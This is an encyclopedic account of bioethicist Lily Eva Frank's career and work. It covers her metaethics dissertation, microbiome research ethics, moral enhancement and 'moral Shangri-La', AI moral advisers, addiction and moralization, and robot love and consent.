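# Lily Eva Frank: career and work in bioethics and the ethics of technology

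## Training in philosophy and medical ethics in New York, to 2014

Lily Eva Frank is an assistant professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. She works on bioethics, moral psychology and the ethics of technology, and has written about robots, digital health and devices meant to improve moral behaviour. Her earlier training in New York combined metaethics, the most abstract part of moral philosophy, with the ethics of clinical medicine.

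Frank studied philosophy and economics at Smith College in Massachusetts, where she earned her bachelor's degree in 2004. In 2007 she began both a doctorate at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY) and an ethics fellowship at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, which she held until 2013. She also taught at Hunter College and Queens College, both part of CUNY. Steven Cahn supervised her dissertation, which she defended in February 2014. The other committee members were Jesse Prinz, Hagop Sarkissian, Stefan Baumrin and Rosamond Rhodes. Rhodes, a bioethicist at Mount Sinai, also co-authored Frank's main medical studies of these years.

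### Metaethics and the amoralist

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. For example, two doctors can agree that lying to a patient is wrong, but one thinks they have recognised a fact, while the other thinks they have expressed disapproval and that there was no fact to recognise.

Moral realists side with the first doctor. They hold that there are objective moral facts, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Naturalist moral realists add that these are natural facts, open in principle to ordinary inquiry. Being healthy, for example, consists in a complicated set of facts about a body, which people learn about by investigating bodies. A naturalist can say that wrongness likewise consists in a complicated set of facts, perhaps about human needs and what damages them. Frank's dissertation belongs to the branch of this view called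 Cornell realism, after the university where several of its founders worked.

Philosophers use the term "amoralist" for someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong, such as breaking a promise to a sick friend, but does not care at all. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily motivates, so they think an apparent amoralist must be insincere or must not understand what "wrong" means. Externalists think amoralists are possible because whether a moral judgment motivates someone depends on what else is going on in that person's mind.

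David Brink, who made the amoralist central to the case for externalism, argued that philosophers should take such a person seriously rather than exclude them by definition. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added that the burden of proof falls on internalists. When a competent speaker makes a moral judgment and seems unmoved by it, an observer would consider indifference as one possible explanation, and internalists need an argument for ruling it out in advance.

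### The dissertation: two objections in one

This matters to realism because J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective moral facts would be "queer", or utterly unlike anything else in the universe. A person who knew one would thereby know what to do and be motivated to do it. Facts about rocks, cells and interest rates do not have this effect, so Mackie concluded that there are no objective moral facts.

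In *Moral Motivation and the Authority of Morality* Frank answers that this charge is really two charges, and that people find it persuasive partly because they run the two together. The internalism objection is about motivation. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A sincere moral judgment necessarily motivates the person who makes it.
2. A belief about a natural fact does not motivate by itself. (Believing that the kettle is hot moves people only if they want tea, or want not to burn themselves.)
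3. So moral judgments are not beliefs about natural facts.

The authority objection is about what people should do, regardless of what they feel like doing. Moral demands matter a great deal in directing a life, and they seem to override other reasons for acting. If wrongness is just a complex natural property, why should it have that authority over what anyone does?

*The Normativity of Morality* (2000), a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, had already separated motivation from authority, also in support of naturalism. Frank emphasizes how completely separate the two are. People can lack any wish to do their duty, and can badly want to do something wrong. Someone who is deeply depressed can owe a friend a visit and have no desire to go, while someone bent on revenge has a very strong desire that they should not act on. A theory of what motivates people therefore does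 not settle what place morality should have in their lives.

Against the internalism objection, Frank rejects the first premise. Moral judgments, on her account, neither motivate necessarily nor motivate by themselves. She calls her version pluralistic externalism, and argues that it can meet the usual objections better than any other form of externalism. (She would later use externalism to defend moral technologies.)

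The toughest of those objections comes from Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith starts from what he calls a striking fact, that when a good and strong-willed person changes their moral judgment, their motivation reliably changes too. For example, a voter who believes it right to vote for one party, and is then persuaded by a friend that it is right to vote for the other, becomes motivated to vote for the other. Internalists can explain this because they hold that motivation comes with the judgment. Externalists have to add a standing desire that gets redirected each time, and the obvious candidate is a desire to do whatever is right, under that description. But Smith argues that good people care directly about their children, their friends and honesty, and that someone who cared about these only because they were "right" would have made a fetish of morality.

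Smith's internalism is also harder than the simple kind to refute with the example of an amoralist or a depressed friend, because it requires only that people who judge an act right are either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Depression then counts as a failure of rationality rather than a counterexample. Smith's view also makes it harder for Frank to separate the two objections, because it ties authority to a rational person's motivation, and examples of listless or vengeful people do not undermine that connection.

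Smith's argument is strongest if a single desire has to explain every case, and a pluralist can deny that any single desire does. Sympathy may lead someone to act on a new judgment in one case, and shame or loyalty in another. Sometimes the motive is simply the wish to do right, which is not fetishistic in a person who is tempted or does not yet know what the right thing is. The pluralist's account is less tidy than Smith's. Its various motives have to track changes of judgment as reliably as his one mechanism does, and whether they can is partly a question for psychology.

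### Who owes an explanation of authority?

Frank begins her answer to the authority objection by defending a limited account of authority. This is sensible, since the more authority a realist claims for morality, the more there is to explain. She also argues that every metaethical theory faces the difficult task of explaining why morality should govern anyone, and that nothing suggests naturalists are worse placed to do this than their rivals.

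This works well against non-naturalists, who think that moral facts lie outside the natural order, because calling a fact non-natural does nothing to show why anyone should obey it. *Explaining Practical Normativity* similarly argues that non-naturalists explain so little themselves that their pessimism about naturalism loses much of its force. The paper goes further and argues that naturalists have reason to be optimistic once the two views are judged against each other.

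This reply works less well against Mackie. Someone who denies that morality has any authority only has to explain why people believe in it, which is much easier than explaining the authority itself. The naturalist therefore cannot answer Mackie by pointing to the difficulties of other views, and the limited account has to succeed on its own merits. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, avoids the problem more easily by holding that moral facts are only ever about goodness and badness, never about reasons or obligations, which leaves no special authority to explain. Frank still speaks of what people should do, and so still has to explain that authority.

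### De minimis risk and the human microbiome

At Mount Sinai, Frank worked on more concrete problems. In 2007 the US National Institutes of Health launched the Human Microbiome Project to map the bacteria, viruses and other microbes that live on and in the human body. One of the project's grants funded "Human Microbiome and the Social Fabric", a working group that spent two years on ethical questions. The group's work led to a proposal, *De Minimis Risk* (Rhodes, Azzouni and colleagues, 2011), which had 26 authors, including Frank.

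American rules already had a category for research that poses "minimal risk". Under the federal definition, reproduced in University of Portland's *Minimal Risk*, the harm or discomfort such a study may cause is no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. According to Lo's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, the study may qualify for expedited review by the institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, and the board may sometimes waive or modify informed consent. To grant a waiver, the board must also find that it will not harm participants' rights and welfare and that the research would be impracticable without it. Where appropriate, participants must also learn of the research later.

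The working group wanted a category below this one, defined as "a degree of risk so low that harms are nominal and unlikely" (quoted in Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Help, hope and hype*). The group aimed to relax the rules on informed consent and privacy, which *De Minimis Risk* presents as burdensome.

Microbes prompted this partly because they are so easy to collect. Most sampling, as Ma and colleagues describe it, takes a swab of the skin, mouth or nose, some saliva, or stool that participants collect themselves, though taking gut samples by endoscopy adds some risk. The other reason is that microbiome research needs samples from a broad public and not just from a few people with one disease, as Rhodes (2016) points out in *Ethical issues in microbiome research and medicine*. She asks whether those who expect to benefit but refuse to contribute are free-riding on the altruism of others.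 Her question does not start from the individual's consent, which research ethics has put first since the Nuremberg Code.

Knoppers, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *A human rights approach to an international code of conduct*, apply the idea beyond swabs to genetic and clinical data. Citing a list by Hansson and colleagues, they include stored samples, medical registries, patient records, and questionnaires or interviews with competent adults. They argue that research whose only risks are informational should face lighter rules than a trial that intervenes in someone's body.

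Informational risks are real, though. In *The Human Microbiome Project*, the project's own researchers warned that a person's microbes might form a unique "signature" that could compromise their privacy. Ma and colleagues write that such data, combined with genetic and medical records, might reveal a person's travel, sexual practices, and alcohol and drug use. Someone could lose a job or insurance if this information were disclosed. The risks of the swab can therefore fairly be called "nominal and unlikely", but the same is true of the data only if someone keeps the data safe. Knoppers and colleagues accept this, and their version of the category requires keeping personal information from criminal investigators, insurers and employers.

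In 2011, Frank published a commentary with Abraham Schwab and Nada Gligorov called "Saying Privacy, Meaning Confidentiality". As Rhodes explains it, privacy is about a personal domain that others may not enter without permission, while confidentiality is a professional's duty to safeguard information that someone has already disclosed. Which of the two applies to a stored sample matters in practice, because research requires a lot of sharing and confidentiality allows it within a protected circle.

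Wilets, Martin and Silverstein (2012), also at Mount Sinai's medical school, disagreed in *De minimis risk proposal offers little to current approach*. The complaint in their title has some force, because if boards can already speed up reviews and waive consent, a new category mostly adds predictability. That would help a researcher with thousands of swabs to collect, but it is a smaller gain than one would expect from such an ambitious proposal.

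Federal regulators, meanwhile, were considering the opposite change, a revision of the research rules that would have required advance consent for later studies on stored samples, even samples with the donor's identity removed. *Our Theater of Anonymity* connects this plan to publicity about past abuses, including the cell line that came from Henrietta Lacks's tissue without her knowledge or consent. The final rule, in 2017, dropped the requirement for de-identified samples but did not create a de minimis category.

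The working group published its longer treatment as a book, *Human Microbiome*, in 2013. Frank was first author of the opening chapter, on the science and its history, and co-wrote the chapters on privacy and research ethics.

### Teaching doctors to reason about ethics

Frank's other project at Mount Sinai examined whether a medical school can assess its students' ability in ethics. Favia, Frank and colleagues published the results in 2013, with Frank as equal first author. Students received clinical cases and had to identify the ethical principles at stake, apply them, and argue for a resolution. The Mount Sinai group taught these students that medicine has ethical principles of its own, and more of them than the standard four (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), whereas most textbooks treat medical ethics as everyday morality applied in a hospital.

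Pairs of graders marked the same written exercises and came within five points of each other on 119 of them, or 87%. When two graders disagreed significantly, the researchers told both and asked them to mark the exam again, without saying whose mark was higher. They did this to allow for fatigue, since graders had 40 essays to mark in under a week. If the 87% includes these second attempts, it overstates how often two graders would agree unprompted. In normal use, the school planned to have one grader per exam and add a second only for low scores. Three outside experts judged that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and two of them suggested improving it by asking students to consider objections to their own solutions.

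The group also believed that students who understand and accept their professional responsibilities become more disposed to act on them. An externalist can accept this as a claim about how people usually develop, but it needs separate evidence, which a written exam cannot provide.

In 2015, Frank, Gligorov, Rhodes and others published work on a more practical form of teaching that used "standardized patients", people who play a patient from a script. Mount Sinai's listing for the *Simulation in Healthcare* paper places these encounters in the master's degree in bioethics, so the learners were future ethics consultants, whereas the other studies involved medical students.

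In *Improving third-year medical students' competency in clinical moral reasoning* (2016), Cummins, Mendis and colleagues reported on two additions to the third-year course meant to raise students' scores on the test. The first was a written ethics project with faculty comments. Students who did it in 2013 scored 12.5% higher than the 2011 students, who had not, and were significantly better at justifying a resolution. The second was a glossary of ethical terms, which half of the 2013 students received for the assessment. They were significantly better than their classmates at identifying which principles were relevant to a case and explaining how those principles conflicted.

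The glossary result comes from a better comparison than the written project result, because both halves of the class sat the exam in the same year. The gain from the written project could be partly due to a stronger class or other changes between 2011 and 2013. It is less clear what students learned from the glossary. Students will find it easier to name the relevant concepts with a list in front of them, and Cummins and colleagues credit the improvement to "access to a glossary", which does not show that students could do as well without one.

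## The move to Eindhoven and the study of moral technologies, 2015 to 2019

In 2015, Frank spoke in Utrecht and Amsterdam about electronic medical records and patients' trust in their doctors. She was working at TU/e by March 2016, when she and the philosopher Michał Klincewicz presented a paper at Stanford that lists her address as Eindhoven.

Frank was already interested in moral enhancement when she left New York. Forsberg and Douglas explain in *Moral enhancement* that moral enhancements aim to make a person morally better, for example by getting them to do the right thing more often or from better motives. Most of the debate is about moral bioenhancement, which uses biomedical means such as drugs that reduce aggression or amplify empathy. Frank gave talks on the subject in Atlanta, Sacramento and Oxford between October 2013 and April 2014. The title of the Sacramento talk included the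 phrase "metaethical considerations", and metaethics also led her to work on artificial intelligence.

Klincewicz, then at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, had been writing with her since at least 2013, when they published a short commentary on consciousness in a neuroethics journal. They later wrote together about dating apps and about AI in medicine.

### What the builder of a moral machine has to assume

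In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (2016), Frank and Klincewicz argue that anyone building an AI to make moral judgments has to take sides in metaethics. A builder who is a moral realist can hope for a machine that detects moral facts people have missed, which they compare to a microscope. It might pick up effects of moral properties that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It might also avoid known distortions, such as people becoming less willing to help each victim as the number of victims rises.

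An anti-realist thinks there are no independent moral facts for a machine to detect. An anti-realist builder can at most aim to make a machine that forms moral judgments as people do, flaws included. This machine is compared to a weather forecasting model. A realist could build it too, since it only has to copy human psychology.

Copying human psychology also requires choosing between theories of moral judgment. Cognitivists think moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists think they are more like desires or expressions of emotion. Beliefs are easier for an engineer, because sentences can express them and the programming languages that Frank and Klincewicz had in mind, such as PROLOG and LISP, process symbols and sentences. Nobody knows what it would take to give a machine the feeling of fear. Internalism also makes the task harder, because a machine's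 judgments would have to motivate it to count as moral judgments. Externalism allows for a machine that can tell right from wrong without being motivated by the difference, as some psychopaths apparently can.

Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the combination easiest for an engineer to build is anti-realism, cognitivism and externalism. Frank had defended externalism in her dissertation, but also realism, so this combination is not her own view. Few philosophers hold it. The nearest match is fictionalism, which holds that moral judgments are systematically mistaken but that people should keep making them because they are useful. Frank and Klincewicz accept a reviewer's point that being easy to build does nothing to make a theory true.

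Their argument supports a weaker conclusion than anti-realism. If a simulation of human judgment is compatible with every view about moral facts, its builder can stay neutral among those views. The case for cognitivism is also dated. Language models learn from human writing and produce fluent moral judgments, although their makers never had to decide whether such judgments are beliefs or attitudes. These models are much closer to simulating human judgment than to detecting moral facts.

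Two years later, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) turned from the difficulty of building such systems to the risks of using them. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* considers AI advisers for criminal sentencing, hospital ethics and counter-terrorism. An adviser based on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is a problem because nobody has an agreed method for discovering those facts. A chemist can run an experiment to test whether a new molecule behaves as predicted. If an AI recommends giving a liver to one patient and the doctors think it should go to another, they have no comparable way to find out whether the recommendation reflects something they missed or is a mistake.

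Human biases make this worse. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease expected to kill 600. They preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same certain option was worded as 400 deaths, they preferred the gamble. An engineer who built such intuitions into a realist adviser would be presenting an effect of wording as a moral discovery.

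Klincewicz and Frank compare an anti-realist adviser to a food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are ultimately a matter of taste. Such an adviser is safer because it does not present its opinions as moral facts, but it is then unclear why anyone should build it or listen to it. Its values would probably be those of its designers or their society, so it would mostly tell people what they already believed. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism carries fewer serious risks for now but removes much of the reason for the project.

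This puts too much weight on the builder's philosophy. A patient who loses a liver because of bad advice is harmed just as much if the engineers were anti-realists. The risk is lower only if users treat the advice as opinion, and Klincewicz and Frank worry that medical boards and politicians would take it more seriously. An anti-realist adviser could also be quite useful, for example by telling people when they choose differently because "200 saved" has become "400 dead". Most people would want to know this, whatever they think about moral facts. Klincewicz returned to AI as an aid to people's own moral reasoning in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (2022), written with O'Neill and Kemmer.

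### Enhancement without drugs

Frank and Klincewicz also looked for ways to improve people without machines or medicine. They wrote *Drugs and Hugs* (2018) with Marta Sokólska, basing it partly on her master's thesis in cognitive science.

Supporters of bioenhancement often assume that traditional moral education is inadequate. The three authors agree about education based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as stages in reasoning. But they argue that psychology has since changed. There seems to be no separate moral faculty for a teacher to train or a drug to boost, and moral behaviour depends on many ordinary processes of thought and feeling. They adopt a model of personality in which these processes interact with the situation, including a person's mood and company. For example, someone might be patient with children but unkind to colleagues whenever a deadline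 is close. Moral education could then work on that pattern.

The research they draw on includes prison reading groups, theatre training for medical students, pets for children, and programmes in Colorado and Arizona in which prisoners work with wild horses. They say indirect methods could achieve results similar to those of direct interventions, with fewer risks. The lower risk is easy to believe, but the claim of similar results is weaker than it sounds because most moral bioenhancement was still speculative.

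### Moral Shangri-La

Frank's main contribution to the subject, *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019), began as a talk at a conference on designing moral technologies in Ascona, Switzerland, in July 2016. The talk won the conference's prize for best contribution.

Frank uses "moral technology" to mean any drug, device or designed environment meant to improve moral behaviour, including brain stimulation and a fitness tracker that reminds its wearer to do a daily act of kindness. Some examples already existed. Researchers at TU/e were studying whether the colour and brightness of street lights could reduce aggression in nightlife areas, and an experiment in London used paintings of babies' faces on shopfronts to discourage vandalism.

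Frank asks readers to imagine a world full of such things, which she calls a moral Shangri-La after the hidden paradise in James Hilton's novel *Lost Horizon*. A resident wakes to soft light and pleasant smells, and eats a vegan breakfast, having lost the taste for meat after a series of treatments. The news reports an earthquake in Indonesia. The resident takes a daily dose of "Empathico", an imaginary drug that helps people picture thousands of victims as individuals, and gives money to the relief fund. Later, at the office, the resident starts a gossipy email. The keyboard detects stress, releases a faint smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break.

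People in this world behave well with very little effort. Frank calls this moral offloading, by analogy with letting a phone keep track of appointments. She assumes that such technologies are possible and that they would steer people towards what is right, then asks whether people would lose anything valuable.

They would lose moral struggle, a term Frank uses broadly to cover temptation, agonising over what to do, and guilt afterwards. It includes the distress of nurses who know what a patient needs but cannot provide it because of hospital rules or a lack of time. Frank had co-written teaching material on moral distress for specialists in newborn care in 2014. The term also includes the regret people feel after a dilemma in which every option broke some obligation.

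Her question is whether moral progress depends on all this. By progress she means discovering and applying new values, or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm. She considers four ways in which struggle might help:

1. Struggle can make people reflect. Someone who feels guilty about cancelling on a friend may start to think about what friendship requires.
2. It can make people act. Distressed nurses sometimes become whistleblowers, and engineers may invent something that removes a dilemma.
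3. It can lead to new moral ideas, such as strategies of nonviolent resistance. People who leave their decisions to technology might lose the skills needed for this.
4. It can prevent complacency. People who never face a hard choice may assume that they and their institutions are already as good as they can be.

### Can there be progress without struggle?

One of Frank's two arguments against the claim that progress needs struggle is that a moral Shangri-La might have no room left for progress. She admits that this is overly optimistic, and adds that people could recognise moral perfection only from within a particular moral theory.

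Her better argument is that progress has other sources. If an electronic reminder prompts a doctor to greet patients warmly, the doctor may have more attention left for deciding whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. People who behave well in one area may also notice similar cases they had overlooked. Frank's example is that growing acceptance of lesbian, gay and bisexual people in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

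Frank also expects less stress and more happiness. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that people with more self-control felt better from moment to moment and were more satisfied with their lives, apparently because conflicts between their goals troubled them less. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is what matters, would already count this as moral progress. Frank calls the evidence on whether happier people behave better "extremely inconclusive".

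These examples prove less than she needs. The doctor still has to struggle with the dementia case, so the technology has moved the struggle to where it matters more. Many people went through years of painful conflict with their families and their own beliefs before attitudes to gay rights changed, so that change did not come through offloading. The example shows that one struggle can make the next one easier. It would be safer to conclude only that people could give up a lot of routine struggle without slowing moral progress.

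Frank also does little to answer the worry about losing moral skills, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor had called "moral deskilling" in 2015. A doctor who never has to think about small ethical matters may be less prepared for the large ones, in which case saving attention on the small ones would do more harm than good.

The biggest difficulty is the assumption that the technology gets morality right. If people in 1900 had perfected moral technologies and built their own values into them, men who denied women the vote would have felt calm and generous while doing so, and the technology would have removed the discomfort that might have made them reconsider. Frank rules this case out by stipulation, which is fair in a thought experiment, and she acknowledges that one group's moral improvement may be another's decline. But she and Klincewicz had warned a year earlier that a moral AI could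 entrench the values of its time and place. Real moral technologies will contain mistakes, and struggle is one way people find them, so her conclusion needs much more argument before it applies to actual devices.

Some of the psychology was also already in doubt. Frank hopes technology will help people overcome ego depletion, among other weaknesses. This is the idea that self-control is a limited resource that runs down with use and takes time to recover. Her references include a 2014 paper by Carter and McCullough that asks whether publication bias had led psychologists to overestimate the evidence for it. This weakens her argument only a little, since doctors are short of time and attention even if willpower never runs out. A more serious problem is that Hofmann's findings are correlations about people who have self-control themselves, so they do not show that someone would be equally content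 if a keyboard supplied it.

### Virtue, duty and borrowed motives

Frank accepts that people might lose something other than progress, and discusses two such objections. The Aristotelian objection is that virtuous people know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake, whereas the resident of Shangri-La may be kind because the street smells of baking. She replies that people who are still learning to be good often act from other motives, and that technology could help train them until kindness becomes a habit. Devices could also occasionally remind users why they were designed to work as they do. People who have agreed to change their surroundings to improve their behaviour understand in general terms what they are doing, even when they are not thinking about it.

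The training reply only works for technology that people could eventually do without. In Shangri-La nobody seems to stop taking Empathico.

The Kantian objection is that an act has moral worth only if a person does it out of duty. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who treats customers fairly because it is good for business. He does the right thing but earns no moral credit. A donation prompted by a drug-induced feeling looks similar. The bioethicist John Harris likewise argues that people under the influence of some enhancements would not be making moral decisions, even if the world became less violent as a result.

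Frank answers with the externalism of her dissertation. If moral action requires both a moral belief and a separate desire, then technology can strengthen the desire and leave the person's belief and respect for duty intact. But this does not really satisfy Kant, who thinks duty has to be the motive. If Empathico supplies the desire that leads to the donation, the donor's respect for duty may be intact without having motivated the donation. Frank's stronger suggestion is that a device can remind people of a duty and leave them to act on it, and that they can choose to live with such devices because they take morality seriously.

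She concludes that designers need to get moral psychology right before they go further. Liu, Moore and colleagues, including Vallor, later applied moral psychology to proposals for AI systems that advise people on moral decisions.

Recent work on AI gives more reason for caution about offloading, which Frank imagines as a way of doing one's duty with less effort. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, even though the more prosocial participants were likelier to involve it. It seems that people who would have felt bad about keeping the money used the AI to feel less responsible while doing less of their duty.

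In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) grants something close to Frank's assumption. She argues that even if an AI always reached the same conclusions as human experts, judges and doctors who left high-stakes decisions to it would degrade their own dignity and that of the people concerned. In her view, someone whose life or liberty is at stake is owed a decision that a moral agent takes responsibility for. Frank could agree with much of this, because the doctor in her example automates the greeting and makes the difficult decision in person. But Susienka's argument does imply that an AI's correct answers are not enough to settle which decisions people may leave to it.

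### Addiction and moralization

Using technology to improve moral behaviour requires deciding which behaviour is a moral matter. Frank had worked on this question with Saskia Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Twente. In *Addiction and Moralization*, Frank and Nagel (2017) use "moralization" for the process by which a preference becomes a moral value. Smoking is the standard example. Over about fifty years, many Western countries went from treating it as a personal habit to treating it as a moral violation, and people's disgust at smoking is now more closely related to their moral disapproval than to their beliefs about its health risks.

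Frank and Nagel asked whether the way people understand addiction affects how much they moralize it. The usual medical view is that addiction is a chronic brain disease that causes compulsive behaviour. Critics point out that many people quit without treatment, whereas people with diabetes cannot recover by deciding to produce more insulin. The neuroscientist Marc Lewis argues that addiction is a deeply learned habit, and that the brain changes associated with it resemble those of someone who keeps going back to a lover. If the critics are right, people might return to blaming addicts for their condition.

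Frank and Nagel argue that this does not follow. On the account of responsibility they use, people are responsible to the extent that they can recognise reasons and act on them. Disease can weaken this ability, but so can habits and social circumstances. The ability also varies between situations, so someone may be able to resist cocaine on most days but not at a gathering where she feels uncomfortable. A person can therefore be less responsible without having a disease.

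They add that calling addiction a disease has not ended blame. In one study, about two thirds of doctors had negative attitudes towards people addicted to alcohol, the same proportion as in the general public. But another of their examples suggests that medical language reduces blame. Health care providers who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to agree that he was to blame and deserved punishment than those who read about someone with a "substance use disorder".

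Their solution also depends on reduced responsibility, so it leaves people who remain largely in control open to blame. Hanna Pickard's answer for these cases, as *Neuroethics Symposium Special Issue on The Biology of Desire by Marc Lewis* describes it, is that people can treat addiction as involving choice without moralizing it if they are careful about what they mean by responsibility. A clinician could then ask a patient to take responsibility for stopping without condemning them for having started.

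### Mobile support for behaviour change

Frank and Nagel also worried that moralization draws attention away from the social causes of ill health. They cite the sociologist Deborah Lupton, who argues that self-tracking technology encourages people to see health problems as failures of self-control, to be solved by more tracking. Frank herself joined a research programme on this kind of technology, "Mobile Support Systems for Behavior Change", in which philosophers and psychologists at TU/e worked with Philips Research to study apps and devices that help people live more healthily. According to the university, the programme ran from June 2017 to August 2023 under Anthonie Meijers, and its members included Philip Nickel and Iris Loosman.

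The first of the programme's three problems was trust. A health app combines a device with a "cloud" of data, its effects are often unpredictable, and users cannot see how it decides what to recommend, so they have little basis for deciding whether to trust it. Consent is difficult for the same reasons, especially if the app keeps adapting to the user's habits and physiology. Frank's reply to the Aristotelian objection had relied on people agreeing to change their own surroundings, and they can hardly do this if they do not know what they are agreeing to or if, as with street lighting, nobody asks them.

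The programme's researchers were also concerned that external rewards would replace intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, with a weaker motive. For example, someone who enjoys walking may get an app that awards points for it, begin to walk for the points, and then stop when the points no longer seem worth it. This concern complicates Frank's use of externalism in 2019, because even if technology can supply a missing desire without changing a person's moral beliefs, it may weaken the desires that the person already had.

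In February 2018 Frank discussed the ethics of these technologies on a panel in London with Andreas Spahn and Joel Anderson, among others. The three later edited a book on the subject, *Ethics of Behaviour Change: Beyond Nudge* (Bloomsbury, 2025). A "nudge" is a change to people's surroundings that influences their choices without giving them reasons, such as always placing sustainable food at eye level in Shangri-La's supermarkets.

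## Robots, love and consent: the work with Sven Nyholm, 2016 to 2023

Frank's other regular co-author in these years was the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Both belonged to the Philosophy and Ethics group in Eindhoven when they published *Robot sex and consent* (2017). Their book chapter on robots and love came out a month later, and they kept writing together after Nyholm moved to Utrecht.

A sex robot is a humanoid robot designed for sexual use, with some ability to move and respond. Hardly any existed in 2017. David Levy, an early enthusiast for love and sex with robots, thought genuine ones had only just come on sale in 2019. The debate was therefore mostly about future machines, and many participants expected harm. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (2020), a review of the research, names Kathleen Richardson as the most cited critic. Richardson compares the female sex robot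 to a prostitute or a sex slave, and argues that making and using such robots reaffirms that status for women in general. Other writers find the comparison vague and point out that different designs are possible.

### Could a robot love someone back?

In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) ask whether love between a person and a robot could be mutual. People get attached to all sorts of objects, so the doubt is about whether a robot could love a person back. Nyholm and Frank give two reasons why the question matters. Mutual love might ease the worry that sex robots encourage people to treat others as objects, and most people think sex is more valuable within a loving relationship.

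Levy had judged robots by their behaviour. Nyholm and Frank criticise this test, which does seem too easy to pass, since a good actor can behave lovingly without being in love. They instead draw up a "job description" for a robot lover from three ideas that philosophers associate with love.

One idea about love, which goes back to Plato's *Symposium*, is that lovers are a good match. In an interview with the University of Michigan, Nyholm says that the robot would need its own values, likes and dislikes, and the person would have to live up to them. A robot that adores whatever its owner does would suit any owner, so it isn't matched with anyone in particular.

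Lovers also value each other as particular individuals. Someone who would happily replace a partner with someone younger or wealthier does not love that partner. A robot would fail this requirement if it transferred its affection to its next owner.

The last idea is steadfast commitment. An engineer can program a robot to follow someone around, but that does not make the robot committed. A human partner's loyalty means something because the partner could leave and chooses not to, which is why Nyholm and Frank connect love with agency and free will. To sell a committed robot, a manufacturer would have to make one that could leave, and few customers would buy it.

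Nyholm and Frank conclude that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, and unlikely any time soon. The claim that it is possible in principle is a weak one, because it depends on whether machines can have minds like ours. If they can, they can presumably love; otherwise, a robot could behave exactly like a loving partner without feeling anything.

A bigger problem with their hope of answering the critics by appealing to love is that a robot with its own values, attached to one person and free to leave, sounds like someone whom nobody should be able to buy. Love would then remove the worry about treating people as objects only by creating a new person whose treatment would be a concern.

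The three ideas can also conflict. In *Online dating and love robots*, Natasha McKeever worries that if technology makes good matches easy to find or build, people might come to think of "making things work" with a partner as they now think of getting a kettle fixed when they could simply buy another one. People would then have better matches but be less committed to their partners.

### Could a robot consent?

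In *Robot sex and consent*, Frank and Nyholm argue that if the law comes to treat robots as "electronic persons", sex with them raises the question of consent, because sex between human persons is permissible only with consent. They ask whether robot consent is conceivable, possible and desirable, and consider reasons for answering yes and no to each question.

The condition was topical because the European Parliament had backed the idea of electronic persons in February 2017. But according to the University of Kent's *We need to talk about sexbots*, the Parliament still thought of robots as tools. It mainly wanted to make their owners liable for damage. Legal personhood alone does not raise the question of sexual consent, since companies are legal persons in a similar sense and the question does not arise for them. It would arise for a robot with a will or interests of its own, whether or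 not the robot was legally a person.

It is conceivable that a robot could give or refuse consent if it became conscious, even though robots are property and asking property for consent normally makes no sense. *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (Danaher, 2017) begins with the television drama *Humans*, in which a few household robots have become conscious and struggle for freedom and respect. Viewers can easily understand what it would mean for one of these robots to refuse.

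Whether a robot can consent to sex depends on what consent is. If it is an act of communication, such as saying yes or signing a form, a machine can perform it. Frank and Nyholm expect that future robots will be able to perform the functions people associate with considering a sexual proposition and accepting or declining it. If consent is a state of mind, a robot would also need to have a mind.

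Free will is one difficulty, because a yes only counts if the robot could have said no. Being programmed does not by itself rule out free will, since people's choices also have causes, such as their genes and upbringing. The account that Frank and Nagel used in their work on addiction requires the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and a machine might have that ability. A better objection is that a company with something to sell would be choosing the robot's desires. If someone hypnotised a person into wanting sex with a customer, few people would call the result consent, even if the person could give excellent reasons for it.

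The other difficulty is consciousness. Consent matters because it protects a person's control over their body and life. A robot that feels nothing might weigh up a proposal and decline it, but nobody would be worse off if the user ignored the answer. So showing that robots can perform the functions of consent does not show that their consent matters.

Frank and Nyholm's most interesting argument that robot consent is desirable concerns its effect on sex between humans. One fear about sex robots is that they set a bad example for how humans treat each other sexually. Society could respond by avoiding sex with robots altogether, or by creating forms of it that are morally and legally defensible. Frank and Nyholm suggest that robot sex might set a good example if both the human and the robot could consent. They take this to fit Danaher's view that people should try to make sex robots symbolise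 something better.

For this to work, a robot would sometimes have to refuse, which creates a problem that Robert Sparrow describes in *Robots, rape and representation* (2017). A robot that can say no, struggle and scream allows its owner to act out a rape. But a robot that cannot refuse never indicates consent either, so sex with it arguably also represents rape. According to Universiteit Leiden's *New publication* (2025), Carlotta Rigotti also thinks that simulated consent complicates matters, in a market that mainly serves heterosexual men and risks reinforcing women's subordination.

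Whether a robot that can refuse sets a good example depends on how its owner responds to the refusal. The robot could shut down when it says no, which would at least prevent the owner from continuing. But the customer has paid thousands of dollars, so the manufacturer has a strong incentive to include a setting that turns refusals off.

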